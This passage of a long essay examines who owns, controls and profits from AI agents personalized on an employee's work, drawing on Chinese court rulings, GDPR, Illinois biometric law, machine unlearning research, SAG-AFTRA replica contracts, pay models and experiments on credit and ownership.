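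刘 (2026), *职场经验被AI“复制”，员工数字权益如何保护*, a China Youth Daily article, reports two professors' views on tacit knowledge, the know-how people cannot fully put into words. Fan Wei of the Capital University of Economics and Business argued that it belongs in principle to the worker and that companies should not take it by force. Chen Bing of Nankai University would let a company make reasonable use of know-how that came mainly from its own platform and the employee's core duties, but would require consent and payment for know-how that reflects the employee's own character and creativity. Chen's division is fairer than giving everything to one side, but a court would struggle to apply it to an adapter that mixes both kinds of know-how.

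Chinese copyright law partly answers who owns a skill file, and it favours employees more than American law does. According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons (金杜研究, *企业AI Skill法律实务*, 2026), an employee usually keeps the copyright in a text written for the job, while the employer gets priority use within its business. The employer therefore needs further rights before it can license or sell the file to outsiders.

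A skill that mainly controls steps and tools may instead count as software, which an employer can own more easily if developing it was part of the job. The employer and the employee may therefore own different parts of the same folder. Even if the employee owns some of the explanations, they are not allowed to take or publish the trade secrets and client data in them.

### What Chinese courts have decided

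A court in Hangzhou has ruled on a company's use of an agent with a former employee's cloned voice. The employee, a "virtual artist" who made livestreams and videos, had signed an agreement giving the company all intellectual property from the job. In August 2023 the company asked for voice recordings, saying it urgently needed them for internal testing, and never answered questions about a contract or a fee. After the employee left in September 2024, the company used the cloned voice for a virtual character in livestreams, shopping-centre displays and items on the game platform Steam.

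骆 (2026) reports in *离职员工的声音被AI化用于虚拟角色配音* that the court held the agreement covered intellectual property but not rights of personality. It ordered the company to stop using the voice, apologise in writing and pay 20,000 yuan of the 100,000 the employee had asked for. Neither side appealed. The case is a useful precedent against employers that rely on a general assignment clause, but the ruling depended on whether the public could recognise the voice, and nobody can recognise a person from a decision rule.

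On September 7, 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes. Article 4, printed in full in 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), covers training on someone's voice without consent to produce recognisable synthetic speech. It also covers using a name or portrait to generate a recognisable digital figure. A clone that introduces itself by a former employee's name could fall under this second rule, but an unnamed skill file probably would not.

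Under Article 6, developers may generally train on personal information that is already public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has refused. Office chat logs are not public, so an employer cannot rely on this rule to train on them. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the provisions guide courts in applying existing law and do not create new law. The court left open whether AI output can have copyright. A developer that denies copyright infringement may have to produce its training records. Proof would be easier if courts required the same in personal data cases.

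Employers also have to show that they treated information as confidential. In October a Beijing court published its decision on an insurer that had dismissed an in-house lawyer for uploading audit data to an outside AI service. According to 中国之声's national radio report *员工使用AI辅助办公遭辞退，法院判了！* (2026), a manager had recommended the service, no company rule forbade it, and the insurer could not prove that the file was confidential or that anything had leaked. The court ordered the insurer to take her back. An employer with equally vague rules would have trouble claiming that a departing analyst's skill file contains its trade secrets.

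### Two positions on the "Digital Me"

In Britain and the United States, the debate has focused more on what employers should expect than on court cases. Bloor Research's *Digital Me* (2026), a presentation by a British technology analyst firm, promotes a structured digital version of a person's knowledge, voice and decision-making. The person builds it on infrastructure they control and owns "the data, the model, the output". Under that arrangement, a firm would have to pay to use it, during or after the person's employment.

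Hamilton, Bloor's research director, argues against company ownership in *‘Digital Me’ is turning human capability into corporate assets*. Hamilton writes that firms have always paid for capability and used time as a rough measure of it. Once that capability can keep producing work after its owner has left, Hamilton considers it "extraction" for a company to keep it without giving the person control or a share.

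Josh Bersin, an American human resources analyst, takes the opposing view in *Arriving Now….. The Digital Twin* (2025). He gave everyone in his company of about 45 people a digital twin that draws on their emails, meetings, messages and documents. He says he is not an intellectual property lawyer but suggests that whatever people create at work belongs to the company, and he lists keeping the information of people who leave as a major use of twins.

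Bersin's argument is strong for documents, so Bloor's promise that "you" own the data fits a founder or an independent consultant better than a salaried analyst. Bersin's argument is weaker for imitation, since the Hangzhou court refused to treat owning recordings as permission to clone a voice. Most of Bersin's examples of what a twin does are questions about the company's own affairs, such as unpaid invoices or the latest contact with a client, while Bloor wants a twin to capture how someone reasons. A company has a good claim to a twin that answers questions about its affairs, but a much weaker claim to one that captures a person's reasoning.

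Both sides may overestimate how long a twin stays valuable. Bloor's presentation describes it as an asset that "does not depreciate". Zheng Jianan, a product manager quoted by Hou, calls it a static snapshot of someone who keeps learning. A twin like Bersin's depends on a flow of new emails and meetings, which ends on the person's last day. An analyst's agent may still treat a pipeline as open a year after it has closed. The employer can add the news to its document store, but not the conclusions the analyst would have drawn from it. Her bargaining position is therefore better than it looks, because the employer may need her to keep the agent current.

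### What data protection law adds

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information that relates to them, whoever owns the copyright. An analyst's work emails are her personal data even though her employer owns them. It is less clear whether her reports are, because a gas forecast is about gas rather than about her. But the EU's highest court held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's written exam answers were his personal data, partly because they reflected his knowledge and way of thinking. Using the analyst's reports to model how she reasons strengthens the argument that they are her personal data too.

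An employer needs a legal basis to keep using a former employee's data in an agent. Regulators rarely accept employees' consent, because staff cannot easily refuse, so the employer will usually claim a legitimate interest. The employee can then object, and the employer must stop unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. If her objection succeeds, she can also ask it to erase the data. The employer may still need her correspondence for its accounts or to defend a lawsuit, so she is more likely to get her emails removed from the agent than from the archive.

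The right to data portability gives a departing employee limited help. It covers only data that she provided, and applies only when the employer relies on consent or a contract to process the data. Regulators' guidance excludes what a company derives from the data. She might therefore get some of her messages in a reusable format, but not a profile of her style or an adapter.

Whether she can object to the model itself depends on whether it contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data or obtaining it through queries is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board's example of a model that is not anonymous is one fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic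 their voice. The same reasoning probably covers a text adapter that reproduces training texts word for word. It is less clear whether it covers an adapter that has learned only a preference for short sentences.

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, accepted in February 2025 that cost or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request to exercise these rights when it concerns a trained model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including to its definition of personal data, so anyone relying on these rules should check the current text.

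The GDPR gives biometric data extra protection only when a company uses it to identify someone uniquely, which a voice clone that reads briefings aloud does not do. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is stricter. A company must tell people in writing why it is collecting a voiceprint and for how long, and must obtain a written release. It must destroy the voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the company's last contact with the person, whichever comes first.

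An employer may make the release a condition of employment, so the law does more to ensure that employees are informed than to give them a choice. A person can sue without proving any loss and recover $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted deliberately. Since 2024, a person can recover only once for repeated collection. An employer that deliberately took voiceprints from 40 analysts without releases could owe $200,000.

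The Act excludes writing samples, so it does not protect a person whose agent only writes. It is also uncertain whether every voice clone involves a voiceprint. Software that reduces a speaker's voice to a set of measurements comes close to the Act's meaning of the term, but a stored recording alone probably does not.

### Taking one person out of a model

A right to erasure is useful only if there is a workable way to carry it out. Deleting an adapter tuned on one person's work is easy, but a company may tune a single adapter on many people's work. If it uses the work of 40 analysts and one leaves, retraining on the other 39 is affordable if the company has labelled its training texts by author.

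Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to reduce the retraining. The company divides the data into groups, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. With eight groups of five analysts, when someone left it would retrain only one model, on the texts of the four people remaining in that group. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, because each model learns from less data.

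Other methods adjust the finished model so that it stops reproducing the unwanted material. They cost less, but the information may survive. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports that models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Rounding the weights to four bits, a common way to make models smaller, raised that figure to 83 percent. The treatment had changed the weights so slightly that rounding undid much of it. A former employee who asks the agent a few questions and gets no answer therefore cannot be sure that her data is gone.

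The agent's earlier output can also preserve her habits. If the company keeps three years of briefings in its document store, or trains the next agent on them, her habits will reappear without any of her own emails. American regulators have sometimes required companies to delete more than the source data. A 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built from users' photos. But an American employee has no general right to demand the same from her employer.

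If Ines resigns, her employer can probably go on selling unsigned written briefings in the United States, because the doctrine of general skill protects her only if the employer tries to stop her from working. She may offer clients her own views the next day, but she should not take the agent, whose 600 source documents probably include confidential material. If she works in the European Union, she can object to the use of her emails and ask her employer to retrain the agent without them or delete it. In Illinois, the employer should have obtained a written release before making a voiceprint from her calls. If the professional clone of her voice is in her own ElevenLabs account, she can delete it. The agent will not include what she learns about the gas market after her last day, so clients who pay $5,000 a month may soon have a reason to call her instead.

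## Writing the agreement before the agent is built

A written agreement can settle much of what the law leaves open, but the parties need to make it early, because once an employer has a person's emails and a working agent, that person has little left to withhold. Performers' agreements offer the most detailed terms to borrow. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen and broadcast performers, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and has since negotiated rules on digital replicas for films, television and commercials.

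### The performers' rules

SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains that the film and television contract distinguishes replicas by how they are created. A producer makes an employment-based replica in connection with a performer's work on a film or series, often by scanning the performer. An independently created replica has no such link to a job, and a producer uses it in a film the performer did not work on. Performers might own these replicas and license them to producers, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024). An agent that an employer personalizes with an analyst's reports resembles the employment-based kind, while one that a consultant builds at home and rents to clients resembles the independent kind.

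For both, the producer must describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms and get the performer's consent. Blanket consent for future films is not valid. Before a scan, the performer normally gets 48 hours' notice and signs or initials the consent separately from the rest of the contract.

Members ratified a new four-year agreement in 2026 with 91.4 percent in favour, Screen Daily reports. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists these changes, among others:

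- A replica that a producer makes from ordinary footage, without a scan, now counts as employment-based.
- Producers must pay at least the union's daily minimum for an independently created replica, and residuals (payments for later showings) where a live performance would earn them. Before, the price was open to bargaining.
- Producers will need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica, for films that start shooting on or after July 1, 2027.
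- A producer that sells a replica stays responsible for how the buyer treats it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the rules in writing.

The rule on ordinary footage is the most useful to office workers. An employer can build an agent from their reports and emails without anything like a scan, so an agreement that covers only deliberate recording sessions would miss most personalized agents.

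### Data, tasks, approval and labels

The agreement should first list the data used to build the agent. An employer will prefer "all work product", because it may want to rebuild the agent later on a better model. The person modelled will want a closed list with dates that leaves out private messages, personnel files and calls that include other people. The employer loses little by accepting a closed list if the aim is to copy a writing style, since a few weeks of emails can be enough.

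The parties also need to decide whether the data may train anything besides this agent. SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract forbids advertisers to train generative AI on members' performances without the union's consent (summarised in SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Under the 2026 film agreement, a producer that sells such training rights to an outside company for a public AI system only has to notify the union and, on request, meet to discuss the deal.

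The next term to settle is what the agent may do. Film producers ask for consent project by project, which would be tedious for an agent that writes every week. The commercials contract is a better model because it lets an advertiser get consent in advance for commercials the performer has not yet been hired for, provided the advertiser describes them, they are for the same advertiser and product line, and production starts within the period in which the first commercial may run. Anything beyond the description needs new consent.

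An agreement for an analyst's agent might permit "weekly written briefings on the gas market for subscribing clients". That would cover next year's briefings, but not staff appraisals, emails sent in the analyst's name or briefings on oil. Employers will object that they cannot foresee every use, so the parties can agree at the start on a price for extra tasks. SHRM, the American association for human resources managers, suggests limiting such agents to tasks consistent with the person's original role.

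Approval of the output is a separate choice. A performer approves a description of the work rather than the finished film, though under the commercials contract she can ask for a copy of anything her replica appears in. An analyst has more reason to want a veto, because a forecast she thinks foolish can damage her reputation with people who may hire her. But checking four briefings a month at half an hour each would take her two hours, and she might share the blame for anything she approved.

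The veto also becomes impractical when she leaves, because an employer won't send its unpublished briefings to someone who now works for a competitor. A sensible clause lets her approve briefings while she is employed. When she leaves, a named colleague takes over the checking and her name is removed from the product the same day.

The label can name her as the briefing's author, attribute it to an AI system fitted to her reports, or leave her out. Her name probably helps sales, so she can price it separately and let the employer have the agent without it. If her name stays on the label after she leaves, the label should give the date of her last contribution, because clients may otherwise assume she has seen this month's figures.

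### Who holds the component and the output

Under SAG-AFTRA's film contract, the employer owns an employment-based replica but cannot use it on another project without the performer's consent and, in most cases, further payment. The union compares this to the reuse of film clips, which studios own but must still clear with the actors who appear in them.

Alternatively, the person can own the component and license it, as Bloor proposes for its "Digital Me". This gives her more control and lets her serve several customers. The arrangement is hard for a salaried analyst to get and of limited use to her, since the component contains her employer's documents and she could not lawfully run it elsewhere. She would do better to accept the employer's ownership, insist on conditions of use, and ask for a copy of the style profile with all company information removed.

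Those conditions need to survive a sale. In its 2024 bulletin, SAG-AFTRA told members that a company buying a bankrupt studio's assets would need their consent for any future use of a replica. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* is more cautious, saying that bankruptcy law may create exceptions. For ordinary sales, the 2025 commercials contract (SAG-AFTRA, 2025) requires the buyer of a commercial to agree in writing to follow the replica rules before using the replica "for any purpose in any field or medium". An employee could ask for the same term, because otherwise her promise to one employer may pass to whoever buys the firm.

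Much of the output has no copyright to assign, so the contract should say what each side may do with the briefings, including whether the employee may show them to a future employer. Most importantly, it should say whether the employer may train the next agent on them, because that would preserve her habits in the new agent.

### Three ways to pay

A producer who uses an employment-based replica of a performer in the film it was made for must estimate in good faith how many days she would have worked and pay her for those days at her daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher. The producer owes nothing extra if her existing pay would have covered those days.

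In commercials, the advertiser pays at least 1.5 session fees for each commercial in which the replica performs, plus the usual fees for showing it. A performer who comes to the studio for one commercial earns one session fee, so using her replica costs the advertiser more in fees than hiring her. The premium does not apply if her session pay already covered the replica's performance.

Deals with individuals can look far more lucrative but pay less. In January 2026 Khaby Lame, the most followed creator on TikTok, agreed to sell his company to Rich Sparkle Holdings, a Hong Kong printing firm, for shares that the parties valued at $975 million. According to *Getting deported by Trump can’t stop top influencer Khaby Lame* (Angelo, 2026), the agreement let Rich Sparkle use his image, voice and behaviour for an AI twin that would make videos in several languages. The firm would have had exclusive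 use of the twin for 36 months.

Rich Sparkle, a printing company, announced in January that the deal was complete, but told the American securities regulator on March 31 that it was not. TheWrap's *TikTok's Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out* reports that by late April the company's share price had fallen from a peak of $150 to $8.52, and no filing had confirmed that Lame's company received its 75 million shares. Edward Klaris, a media lawyer who had no part in the deal, told TheWrap that creators who license a twin should look for guaranteed minimum royalties. Analysts may need the same protection, since many might accept a percentage of income that never arrives.

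Ines's case can be used to compare pay rules over three years, assuming she leaves after the first. Suppose the agent writes four briefings a month, each replacing a day of her work, and that her $104,000 salary comes to $400 per working day. The briefings bring in $5,000 a month, or $180,000 over the three years. The employer could pay her in one of three ways: a one-off fee of $12,000, a tenth of the income from the briefings, or $400 for each day of work the agent replaces. As in the film contract, the $400 payments would start only when her salary stops.

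| Pay rule | Year 1, employed | Years 2 and 3, after she leaves | Total | Total if income halves when she leaves | Total if income doubles when she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off fee | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 10 percent of income | $6,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 |
| $400 per day replaced | $0 | $38,400 | $38,400 | $38,400 | $38,400 |

The amounts depend on the invented figures, and a share of just over 21 percent would match the payment for days. Each rule's effect on behaviour depends much less on those figures.

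A one-off fee is simple, and Ines keeps it if the agent fails. The employer then owes her nothing more however much it uses the agent, so it has a strong incentive to run it as widely and for as long as it can. The fee gives Ines no reason to correct the agent's mistakes or update it with what she has learned.

A share of the income gives her and her employer a common interest in keeping the briefings good, at least while she works there. Once she competes for the same clients, she earns a tenth of what they pay for the agent's briefings and all of what they pay her, so she will try to win them over. The employer can also reduce what she receives by selling the briefings in a package with other services and assigning most of the price to those services. She would need the agreement to fix how package prices are divided and give her the right to have an accountant check the books.

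Payment for days removes most of the saving in wages, so the employer has little reason to replace her just to cut costs. It also makes her departure expensive, which gives the employer a reason to keep her, though it gives her a small reason to leave. But the employer estimates the days and will tend to underestimate them. The rule also works badly for output that no human would have produced. If the agent wrote 40 short briefings a month and each counted as a day, Ines would be owed $16,000 a month out of an income of $5,000, and the employer would switch the agent off. If income halved, she would still take 64 percent of what the briefings earn after she leaves, with much the same result.

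A share with a guaranteed minimum, as Klaris recommends, avoids some of these problems. With 10 percent and a floor of $400 a month while the agent runs, Ines would still receive $18,000 if income held steady. If income halved, she would receive $15,600, compared with $12,000 without the floor.

There is also a limit to what Ines can charge, because the employer could use an agent that isn't modelled on anyone. Film actors face the same competition from synthetic performers. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios would not consider a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI actress Tilly Norwood, which would have made producers pay into a fund what a human would have earned in the role. They agreed instead that they did not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real performer.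 Ines has no such protection, so she can charge at most what it is worth to the employer for the agent to sound like her.

### Duration, exit and death

An employer will ask for a long or unlimited term, since it has paid to build the agent and its clients may have annual subscriptions. The person modelled will want a short one, because the agent competes with her and makes her look out of date as it ages. Under the commercials contract, an advertiser may keep a replica until the last commercial made with it reaches the end of its permitted run, usually 24 months. Any extension must be negotiated separately and can last at most another 24 months. For an office agent, a term ending twelve months after she leaves would cover most annual subscriptions. The agreement should also say that the employer's rights are not exclusive, or she may have trouble building an agent of herself for her next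 job.

Advertisers must permanently delete every copy of a replica within 90 days after their permission ends and certify the deletion in writing. An office agreement needs to specify that "copy" means the adapter, the style profile, the notes in memory, the voice clone, and the index of her documents. The employer can reasonably keep the documents and the briefings clients have already bought.

The terms can also depend on why the person leaves. An employer that dismisses someone because the agent can do her work might owe a higher rate than one whose employee resigns. The union also limits the use of replicas during strikes. Consent to new performances by a replica in commercials is suspended during a strike, and the 2026 film agreement has a similar ban. Office staff could extend the idea to parental leave or a grievance, when an agent that keeps producing work weakens the position of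 the person who has stopped.

Under both contracts, a performer's consent continues after death unless the parties agree otherwise, and a producer that wants new consent must ask the estate or, failing that, the union. An analyst needs a clause on what happens after death more than an actor does, because the laws on dead people's identities would rarely help her family. Ending the licence at her death spares colleagues and clients from hearing her voice afterwards, but letting it run to the end of its term, with payments to her estate, may be better for a family that depends on the money.

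### Responsibility for errors

Suppose the agent tells clients that a pipeline will reopen in March, one of them buys on that forecast, and the pipeline stays shut. The client may blame both the employer that sold the briefing and the analyst whose name or voice it used. The employer chose the tasks, could have checked the text and took the fee, so it should promise to defend the analyst against such claims and pay any damages. The employer is already responsible to the platform for what the agent does.

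Employers will want an exception for errors she caused, which is fair if she knowingly supplied false data. An exception for every briefing she approved is too broad, because she would take on unlimited liability for two hours of checking a month. Money does not repair her reputation, so the agreement should also require the employer to tell clients promptly, under its own name, that the agent made the mistake.

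### Who can bargain for these terms

Stars can negotiate alone, although Lame's case suggests that fame does not guarantee good advice. Union performers get minimum terms without having to be famous, but SAG-AFTRA tells members that a producer may decline to hire someone who will not agree to a scan. Since 2026 the producer has needed a business reason for requesting a scan, but does not have to volunteer that reason. Background actors get less than principals because their pay for the scan also covers use of the replica in the same film, unless the producer uses the replica to avoid hiring them or gives it a principal role.

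Executives are likely to be the first office workers to get such clauses. Kelly Dobbs Bunting, an employment lawyer interviewed by SHRM, expects their contracts to cover ownership, use and pay after employment, and expects similar provisions to reach middle managers and junior staff later. Junior staff may have to accept them as click-through terms of use in their first week, with nobody to negotiate with. Daryl Plummer of the research firm Gartner predicted that within three years 70 percent of new employee contracts would contain clauses on AI versions of employees.

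Bunting notes that signing a staff handbook does not usually waive important rights, and that employers would probably need a separate, clearly written contract. Such a contract gives an employee something to question, but not the power to change it. SHRM recommends voluntary schemes with extra pay and a share of revenue after the person leaves, but acknowledges that most white-collar workers have no collective bargaining. A specialist whom clients ask for by name, or a freelancer who owns her past reports, can still bargain, but a new recruit can at most decline the job.

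Ines was in the best position to bargain before her employer collected anything, since it already owns her reports and work emails. She can still withhold her name and, in many places, her voice, so she should offer those in exchange for the terms she wants. A reasonable agreement would let the agent write only weekly gas briefings, labeled as written by an AI system. It would pay her 10 percent of the income, with a minimum of $400 a month, and make the employer responsible for mistakes. It would end a year after she leaves, with certified deletion. The employer would give up little, because it would keep $4,500 of every $5,000. It can produce unsigned text briefings without her, so if it refuses these terms, she should at least decline to record a voice clone.

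## Who deserves the credit and the money

Most people whose work goes into an agent will never negotiate an agreement about it, and the law often gives nobody copyright in what the agent writes. Without a contract or copyright, they can only argue about what is fair. The theories that lawyers use to justify copyright support different people's claims to a personalized agent's output. Since 2022, researchers have run experiments on whom people credit and blame for AI-written work and whether writers feel that such work is theirs.

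### Three possible owners

In the August 2026 Wolters Kluwer post on AI twins, the legal scholars Mark Fenwick, Paul Jurcys and Vytautas Mizaras wrote that a twin's output could belong to the twin's owner, the user who prompts it, or nobody. They had in mind people who, like them, build twins of themselves, so the twin's owner is also the person it models.

The labour theory of copyright holds that people deserve to own what their work produces, which favours the person modelled. Her AI twin could not exist without the articles, talks and emails she spent years producing, so under this theory its answers should belong to her.

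But the same theory would also reward the millions of people who wrote the text that trained the base model. If income were divided by the number of words each person supplied, an analyst who added 300,000 words of reports and emails to a model trained on ten trillion would earn three cents of every million dollars. A better measure is what the agent's work would lose without her writing. The base model could still write a competent briefing, but it wouldn't sound like her, so her contribution is worth roughly what clients pay extra for the resemblance.

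Employers can also appeal to the labour theory. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher behind it, thought that the turf a servant cut became the master's property. A company that paid for an analyst's reports can argue that it owns them for the same reason.

Personality theory treats a work as an extension of its maker, who should therefore control it. On this view, the twin extends the person's knowledge, judgment and style, and she has an emotional bond with whatever it writes. But a text can resemble someone who has never read it and would disagree with it. *TombWriter* (2026) describes five people who wrote stories with an AI system and claimed the stories as their own, though several distinguished owning a story from recognising their voice in it. An analyst whose employer runs her agent is in the opposite position, because the briefing has her voice but she had no part in writing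 it. Personality theory gives her a better argument for disowning the briefing than for collecting income from it.

In *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026) argue that people should be the moral and legal owners of their twins, because personal data belongs to the person it comes from or describes. Emails complicate this principle, because a message about a client is also the client's data. Owning the twin would also not settle who owns an article that a stranger asks it to write, just as owning a printing press does not give someone ownership of what customers print on it.

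The case for the user rests on incentives. Copyright exists partly to encourage new work, and the article would not exist if the user had not chosen the question and set its scope. Fenwick, Jurcys and Mizaras compare the twin to a painter's brush or a camera, and worry that legal uncertainty could discourage people from using twins. They acknowledge that critics may think a prompt is too small a contribution.

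Users show little sign of needing ownership as an incentive. According to a sponsored article on IP Stars, an intellectual property site, people adopted AI widely even though its output had no reliable copyright protection. The article is one lawyer's commentary, but the industry's growth supports it. If clients pay $5,000 a month for briefings, a company already has a reason to produce them. The person whose future reports would keep the agent current may need an incentive more than the user does, and a rule that gave everything to the user would weaken her incentive.

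The third answer, that nobody owns the output, follows from the human authorship requirement. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) suggests that the law may change, as it eventually did for photographs.

Leaving a personalized agent's output in the public domain is fair to competitors and readers. The main problem is that whoever holds the agent and has the clients, usually the employer, still gets paid, while the person modelled gets nothing.

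Members of the public seem to favour a mixture of these answers. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) reports on a study of 432 people, some of whom made pictures with an image generator for a competition while others judged them. Participants were most likely to assign authorship and copyright to the user and to the artists whose work had trained the model. Including the artists fits the objection that the labour theory cannot stop at one contributor. Participants also rated their own pictures more highly than others did, which suggests that claimants may overestimate their share.

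### Splitting authorship into separate questions

Fenwick, Jurcys and Mizaras propose asking five separate questions about authorship, rather than treating it as all or nothing or choosing among the three answers. They borrow the idea from medicine, where doctors and ethicists distinguish the death of the body, the irreversible loss of brain function and the loss of the person as others knew them. The table applies the questions to Ines's employer, assuming that a colleague requests each briefing and lightly edits it.

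| Question | Who it points to | What the answer could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the underlying knowledge? | Ines, the firm's other researchers and the writers behind the base model | A credit line or a share of income |
| Who initiated the output? | The colleague who typed the request | Little, if the request was routine |
| Who exercised creative control? | The colleague, over the edits only | Copyright in the edits |
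| Who takes responsibility for the final version? | The employer, which sells it | Liability for mistakes |
| Who should receive the economic benefit? | Disputed | A contract, or a rule for cases without one |

The first four questions are mostly about facts, and a company could answer them from its records. The fifth asks what is fair, and the answers to the other four do not settle it. A company could know that Ines supplied most of the distinctive knowledge and still not know whether she deserves 5 percent or 50, or whether her salary has already paid for it. The medical comparison has a similar limit, because a hospital that accepts several concepts of death still has to write one time of death on the certificate. Likewise, a publisher that wants to license a briefing needs to know whom to pay.

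The split is still useful because different people can receive different rewards. A film's credits name hundreds of contributors, although one studio usually owns the film. An employer could likewise own any copyright in a briefing, credit Ines's reports as its source and pay her a royalty, without deciding whether the employer or Ines is "the author".

Researchers are trying to measure contributions more precisely. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) traces who introduced or changed each goal in a conversation, instead of counting who typed which words. This matters for an agent that writes from a short request, because most of its influence lies in small choices the user never noticed. But better measurement may not settle arguments about credit. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, found that people consider originality, effort and control as well as the amount of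 activity when they judge contributions.

### Who gets credit and blame in four countries

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested how personalization changes judgments of credit and blame. Between July and September 2023, they asked 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore to judge a fictional character, Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it.

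Each participant read one of six versions of the story. Robin either wrote the post by hand, got it from a standard language model, or got it from a model fine-tuned on Robin's past writing. The post was either useful to many people or full of harmful disinformation. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. In each country, roughly 70 to 100 people judged each version. Earp and colleagues discarded the handwritten versions in Singapore because of a programming error.

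| Country | Participants | Extra credit for the personalized model over the standard one | Extra credit for writing by hand over the personalized model | Extra blame for the personalized model over the standard one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 448 | 14.3 points | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| United States | 463 | 17.6 | 7.2 | −2.7 |
| China | 603 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Singapore | 288 | 17.6 | No data | 3.7 |

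Robin received 12 to 25 fewer points of credit for using the standard model than for writing by hand. Personalization restored most of the lost credit in Britain and the United States. In those two countries and Singapore, the gain over the standard model was 0.58 to 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The gain in China was small enough to be due to chance. All three gaps between the personalized model and writing by hand favoured writing by hand, but none was statistically reliable.

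Some participants said that a personalized model drew on Robin's own ideas. One British man thought that if the AI had learned from Robin's work, "they can take a lot of credit for the output".

Personalization made little difference to how much participants blamed Robin. Only Chinese participants blamed Robin more for using the personalized model, and that difference was no longer reliable after Earp and colleagues adjusted for experience with and attitudes toward AI. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for writing the same disinformation by hand. Many participants thought Robin should have checked the post, no matter how it was written.

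Philosophers had predicted this pattern, which they call the credit–blame asymmetry. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) explains that someone who relies on AI can still be blamed if things go wrong but earns less praise if they go well. Personalization seems to restore some of the praise without reducing the blame.

The study leaves out an important case, in which an employer runs the agent. Robin supplied the writing, owned the model, typed the prompts and published the result. Nobody asked participants how they would divide credit if a company tuned a model on Robin's work and a colleague typed the prompts. The reasons participants gave suggest that Robin would keep some credit for the ideas, but that is a guess. Participants also judged credit for the good the post did, which is not the same as authorship or a right to income.

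Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty*, showed 774 British participants identical paintings and varied only the description of how the artist had made them. Participants gave an artist more credit for using an AI system personalized to that artist than for using a standard one, and were more willing to call the artist the author. According to a preprint of the study, they also thought the artist had a stronger claim to commercial rights. They did not like the paintings more, nor were they more willing to call them "true art". Buyers may therefore agree that an artist deserves payment for a personalized system's work without wanting to pay more for it.

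### Whether the work feels like one's own

Other experiments have measured how the writers themselves feel. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, had 30 people each produce four postcards about an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose a third from three AI drafts and accepted an AI draft unchanged for the fourth. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writing of half the participants. They told the other half they had done the same but gave them ordinary output.

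Participants felt less ownership of the AI postcards than of the ones they had written themselves. Real personalization made no measurable difference, though with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. For each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author when they posted it online, even though most felt that the text belonged to the AI.

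In a second experiment, 96 people had to choose the author from a menu that included the AI, and 71 of them credited it. When Draxler and colleagues attributed the text to a human ghostwriter called Sasha, 79 credited the ghostwriter. The menu probably explains part of the rise in AI credits, because a blank field does not show the AI as an option.

The models of 2022 imitated people badly, so later results are more relevant. For *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) recruited 176 people in autumn 2025 for three writing tasks of at least 200 words each. Participants wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with an AI system that suggested the next sentence on request, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", the same kind of system presented as a writing coach. For half of the participants, GPT-4o first summarised a sample of their writing in five traits, such as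 tone and sentence structure, and used this summary to shape its suggestions.

After each task, participants rated their sense of ownership on a seven-point scale. Ratings were 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Personalization raised ratings by an average of 0.43 points across all three tasks, including the email, which involved no AI. It raised them by 0.86 points for the cover letter but only 0.34 for the proposal, an increase that could be due to chance.

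People without personalization felt less like the authors of their cover letters than of their emails, by 1.23 points. With personalization, the gap was only 0.47 points. People with personalization also accepted about five percentage points more AI text, so they felt more like the authors while writing slightly less of the text themselves.

The tasks also differed, so part of the drop may come from writing a cover letter instead of an email, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues tested one-sentence suggestions in a single sitting, not an agent that produces a whole briefing. The personalized suggestions also followed each participant's own style, while a colleague who uses Ines's agent would get text in Ines's style.

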